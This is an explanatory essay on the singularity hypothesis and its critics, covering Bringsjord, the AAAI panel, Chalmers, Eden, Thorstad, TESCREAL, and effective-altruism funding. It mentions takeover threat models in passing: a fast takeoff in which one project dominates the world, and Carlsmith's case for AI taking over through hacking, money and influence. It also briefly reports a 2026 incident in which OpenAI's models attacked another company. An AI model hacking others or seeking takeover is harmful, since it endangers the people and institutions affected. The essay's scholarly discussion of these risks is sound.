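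The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called believers in the singularity "fideists", meaning people who rely on faith where they lack arguments. They compared the singularity to a miracle, since both are momentous events that nobody can now observe. They looked for a proof or strong evidence that it will happen and found neither. They also objected to Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will come, arguing that human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can. Nobody has ruled this out, so the premise isn't certain.

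That standard is too strict, because a premise can be likely without being certain. In a reply printed after the chapter, Vinge wrote that pure deduction is little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to compare scenarios and watch for warning signs. Bringsjord's group had itself proposed one such sign, a machine that could write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function, which language models now do routinely.

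A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* replied to the charge of fideism that anyone who thinks the singularity improbable should argue against it directly. A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Nuclear missiles are real, for example, even though nuclear war resembles Armageddon.

The charge is more damaging as a criticism of how people hold the belief. Someone who hopes to escape death has a motive to accept weak evidence, and a believer who changes the date or the definition after every failed prediction can never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky, who once predicted a singularity by 2021, fits this description only in part. He gave up both the date and the reasoning behind it, as someone who responds to evidence should, but he kept the conclusion and found a different argument for it. People also have a motive to reject the belief, since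 most would rather not think that a catastrophe is coming.

### Which versions can fail a test?

Whether the hypothesis resists refutation depends on who is stating it.

| Version | What would count against it | When people could know |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | No such AI by then | 2029 |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2030 at the latest | No such intelligence by then | 2030 |
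| A short burst of self-improvement | AI does nearly all AI research, but progress doesn't speed up | Once laboratories automate that research |
| Chalmers: human-level AI within centuries | No such AI for centuries | Not in our lifetimes |
| Strong horizon claim: nobody can predict what follows | Correct predictions of what follows | Only afterwards |

Critics who call belief in the singularity religious understate how much Kurzweil has risked being proved wrong. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, under detailed written rules. Chalmers's first premise can't be proved wrong for a very long time, but his later ones can be checked against deadlines once human-level AI exists, because he expects each further step to take only decades. The charge fits the strong horizon claim best, which is that something momentous is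 coming and people can't know what it will be.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, criticize both sides more mildly. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. This describes the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis well, since they saw different curves in the same milestones. It is less true of the newer argument about self-improvement, because much depends there on quantities researchers can measure, such as how fast AI systems become more efficient.

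### How academics responded

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked the panel to address the myths and the "potential realities" behind public anxiety. The members, who included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, conferred for several months and then met at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975.

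*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to nearer problems. But some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, so that technical work could show how likely each was.

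The panel's verdict is hard to assess because Horvitz and Selman did not say how many panelists held each opinion or why. They did explain why AI was unlike genetic engineering in 1975, but their reason for calm no longer applies. Biologists had faced sudden advances, while AI researchers openly described their own progress as "somewhat disappointing". A final report was supposed to give the full reasoning, but it had still not appeared when *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report.

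Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint came with two replies. The computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the panel's doubts reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might come soon. He called deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, a promising approach, and today's leading systems are built on it. Vinge, like the panel, valued software that helps people and machines work together. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would get involved, mostly for happy reasons.

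Philosophers joined the debate after Chalmers published his argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. The journal devoted two issues to commentaries in 2012. According to Chalmers, some of the 26 contributors engaged with his article in detail, while others developed their own ideas about the singularity, and his reply concentrated on the first group. *The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) praised the article's clarity and called it "a cunningly devised intellectual trap". The symposium gave the subject standing among philosophers, but no contributor concentrated on the proportionality thesis, so the central argument was tested less thoroughly than the symposium's size suggests.

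*Singularity Hypotheses* grew out of conference sessions that Eden helped to organise in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. He concluded from these sessions that critics and advocates had not yet had a proper debate, so he and his co-editors designed the book to start one. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a contents list for the volume, shows replies to 17 of the 19 essays that follow the editors' overview. Vinge replied to three of the six sceptical chapters, Kurzweil replied to Modis, and Modis replied to Chaisson, a fellow sceptic.

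The format made people be more specific. Bringsjord's group complained that they had searched advocates' writings and found no account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge replied with a minimum standard he called "weak superhumanity", which a machine would meet by passing a demanding Turing test and then running much faster than a person thinks. He expected real superhuman intelligence to involve far more than speed, but a sceptic could at least check whether a machine met this standard.

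The publisher's page for Eden and colleagues' volume quotes the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who wrote that the singularity had finally become an "acceptable topic" for science and philosophy. David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, predicted a rigorous new field that people might call "Singularity Studies". Publishers choose such praise to sell books, but Hutter and Wood were right that the questions would attract more researchers. Most of those researchers have used other names for their field.

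### Did critics attack the wrong target?

In 2016 Eden concluded that critics often attacked the plots of films instead of the scientific hypothesis. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people, whereas most serious writers on the subject worry about machines that are indifferent to people. Eden thought such attacks made the whole debate look illegitimate. He cited an American think tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

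Eden's complaint that critics attribute film plots to serious authors fits journalism much better than scholarship. His examples are two press articles, one in the *Guardian* and one on the technology site Ars Technica. He also acknowledges that philosophers and scientists on his own side, including Hawking, used films to explain the idea.

Several critics had addressed the serious arguments by then. Allen and Greaves wrote about the difficulty of software, Modis about S-curves, and Walsh about diminishing returns. Eden himself called Chaisson's case against a historical break "powerful". The AAAI panel addressed the serious arguments only partly. Its members read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but Horvitz and Selman discussed the idea alongside popular novels and films, and attributed the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". A reader could easily have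 missed that Good, a statistician, had made an argument for the idea.

Eden also claimed that experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive, and that the public saw a bitter dispute only because of misinformation. Grace and colleagues' survey from the same year contradicts this. Their respondents' answers differed by decades depending on where they had studied and how the team worded the question.

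Thorstad agrees with Eden that many earlier criticisms were poor, but for a different reason. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, he says critics thought they could dismiss the idea of a singularity in one sentence by pointing out that "intelligence" is hard to define. He thinks Chalmers answered them by restating the argument without that concept.

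The interview also shows how academic standards affect which arguments get an answer. Thorstad chose to criticize the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it at length, although he thought it was already losing popularity. He says people keep sending him forum posts and chat messages to refute, but only one other argument about catastrophic risk from AI has met a standard that lets him respond in a journal. *AI 2027* "disheartened" him because he thought its creators could have produced careful research but had instead presented weak arguments as a story that would spread online.

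His policy means he doesn't have to chase every blog post, but it also makes him slow to respond. His 2024 paper deals mainly with arguments from 2010 and 2014, and it opens with the AAAI panel, which he describes as recent although it had met 15 years earlier. Much of the newer evidence about self-improvement has come from companies and research groups such as METR, which usually publish on their own websites, so a critic who waits for journal papers will miss a good part of it.

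### From "singularity" to "superintelligence", and back

Yudkowsky's institute started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and the institute's aim changed from hastening the singularity to making it safe. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold the conference and the name to Singularity University, a business-training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

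According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Singularity University uses "singularity" in a much milder sense, to mean roughly the disruption that occurs when a fast-improving technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography overtook film. By that definition, there have been dozens of singularities, none of which ended the human era.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because it had too many meanings and had acquired an almost millenarian air. He wrote instead of an "intelligence explosion" and of a "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called fast if it took days or less and moderate if it took months or years. *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile essay in Current Affairs, credits Bostrom more than Kurzweil with making the idea respectable. The new terms helped, but so did the content, because people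 could try to calculate how many months a takeoff would last, whereas they had mostly argued about what "the singularity" meant.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) spread because experts needed a separate name for machines that rival people across a wide range of tasks. Eden observes that people stopped regarding abilities such as playing chess or recognising images as intelligence once computers had them. AGI doesn't imply runaway growth, which makes it easier for cautious researchers to discuss. In an AAAI survey of 475 researchers for a March 2025 report, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. That doubt is narrower than the 2009 panel's, because a researcher who holds it could still expect AGI to come from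 a new method.

The older ideas and the quarrel over their respectability have continued under newer labels. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a century of progress compressed into a decade, followed by a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Semafor reports that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, have criticised the proposal and reject the belief that superintelligent AI is bound to wipe out humanity, which they call "doomer" thinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says its members are "not exactly de-growthers".

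Technology executives brought the word "singularity" back into use. Altman published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, a year before he, Musk and Clark declared that the event had begun. In August 2026 the founders of the payments company Stripe dated its start to 1 January of that year. A small charity seeking academic allies had good reason to avoid a word that sounded like science fiction, but the head of a famous company has much less to lose. Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that the stigma has lasted longer in universities.

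### Do defenders retreat when pressed?

Thorstad suspects that some of the new vocabulary is a way of avoiding criticism. He says that until recently everybody took a singularity hypothesis to mean that growth in intelligence would accelerate and lead to a fundamental break in history. When he argued against it, some defenders replied that they had only ever meant a "weak" version, in which AI reaches roughly human level without accelerating growth and without far surpassing people. He accuses them of using "weak" to "backpedal" and points out that they cite no earlier source for their definition.

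His account of the history is too simple. His own paper notes that people have understood the term "in a variety of ways". Yudkowsky separated modest core claims from strong ones in 2007, and Vinge's definition required intelligence greater than ours but not a thousand times greater. The weak version that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend is therefore not new, and they defend the strong version as well.

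The complaint is fair when someone narrows a premise but keeps the old conclusion. Bostrom argued that a very fast takeoff could let one project dominate the world before anyone else could react. Someone who now expects only a tenfold speed-up in research can't rely on that scenario, because rivals a few months behind would have time to respond. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson partly address this problem by arguing separately that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety.

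Sceptics have retreated as well. Thorstad mentions critics who say AI will never do some task, only for AI to do it within six months. Critics who then move on to another task without reconsidering their general view are doing what Thorstad accuses defenders of doing.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

In a short 2015 essay for the website Edge, Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, because it was just plausible enough to repeat and had a thrilling punchline about robot rulers. He argued that the alarm distracted people from a more immediate danger, which was that they were handing important decisions to machines that couldn't really think.

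In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, under the acronym "TESCREAL". They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the race to build AGI already harms people, for example by exploiting workers and concentrating power, and that talk of utopia or extinction helps companies escape responsibility. They want developers to build systems with a limited purpose that engineers can test properly.

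The historical part of their argument has the same weakness as the religion charge, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Their practical point is stronger, since engineers can test a system that transcribes speech much more thoroughly than one meant to do everything. The practical point also doesn't depend on whether talk of extinction distracts anyone, because if building AGI causes harm now, it would do so without that talk.

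In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument that such warnings are a distraction. The experiments didn't cover legislators or donors, who can worry about both problems but must divide limited time and money between them.

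Dennett feared that people would rely too much on incompetent machines, while Bostrom feared that they would lose control of competent ones. Some remedies would help with both problems, such as keeping records of what AI systems do and limiting what they can do without permission. The two camps compete more directly when they ask the same donor for money.

### The effect on philanthropy

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis has changed where donors send their money, mainly through effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its members first became known for supporting measures such as malaria nets. Many later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and turned to preventing human extinction. In the interview, Thorstad says such movements have redirected "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of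 dollars a year away from saving lives at about $5,000 each and into AI safety work.

The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, checked the scale and came up with lower figures for 2024.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety, all donors | about $180 million |
| Part of this from Open Philanthropy | about $136 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing | about $280 million |
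| Private investment in AI | about $150 billion |

"Billions" is therefore too high for that year, and even "hundreds of millions" is hard to justify. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety. The figures also don't show how much of the AI money was given because of belief in a singularity rather than other concerns about AI. But the sum is not trivial, since $180 million would save about 36,000 lives at Thorstad's price per life.

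Thorstad also worries that when a large donor enters a small academic field, researchers begin to say what the donor wants to hear. In his view, this has narrowed "AI safety" until it mostly means preventing extinction, which makes it harder to fund work on military AI or data theft. He is partly a counterexample, since effective altruists paid for much of his research, and he credits them with supporting their critics.

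Defenders of the spending reply that AI could be dangerous without any singularity. Thorstad welcomes arguments of this kind, such as one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that relies on ordinary powers like hacking, money and social influence. But he thinks they face three difficulties. If AI advances more slowly, rivals and governments have more time to prevent one system from taking over. Less powerful systems may be unable to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless by then.

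The last difficulty has shrunk, because many forecasters now expect very capable AI within a few years. The second remains serious. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on another company showed that AI models can hack in practice, but such an incident is still very far from the end of humanity.

Thorstad also argues that longtermists need something like a singularity even when they say they don't. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity would then survive about four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one. Now suppose the risk falls to two in a million per century after this one. Humanity would then survive about 400,000 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add 100,000. The enormous value longtermists place on preventing extinction this century therefore depends on the risk falling steeply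 afterwards. According to Thorstad, the most popular explanation for such a fall is that superintelligent AI will protect us.

This is a good objection to claims about the far future, but people alive today are reason enough to care about extinction. Assuming extinction would kill 8 billion people, $180 million spent on AI safety would save as many lives on average as the same money spent on global health if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 220,000. Nobody can measure so small a change or be sure that the spending doesn't make matters worse, whereas researchers have used controlled trials to measure the effects of malaria nets.
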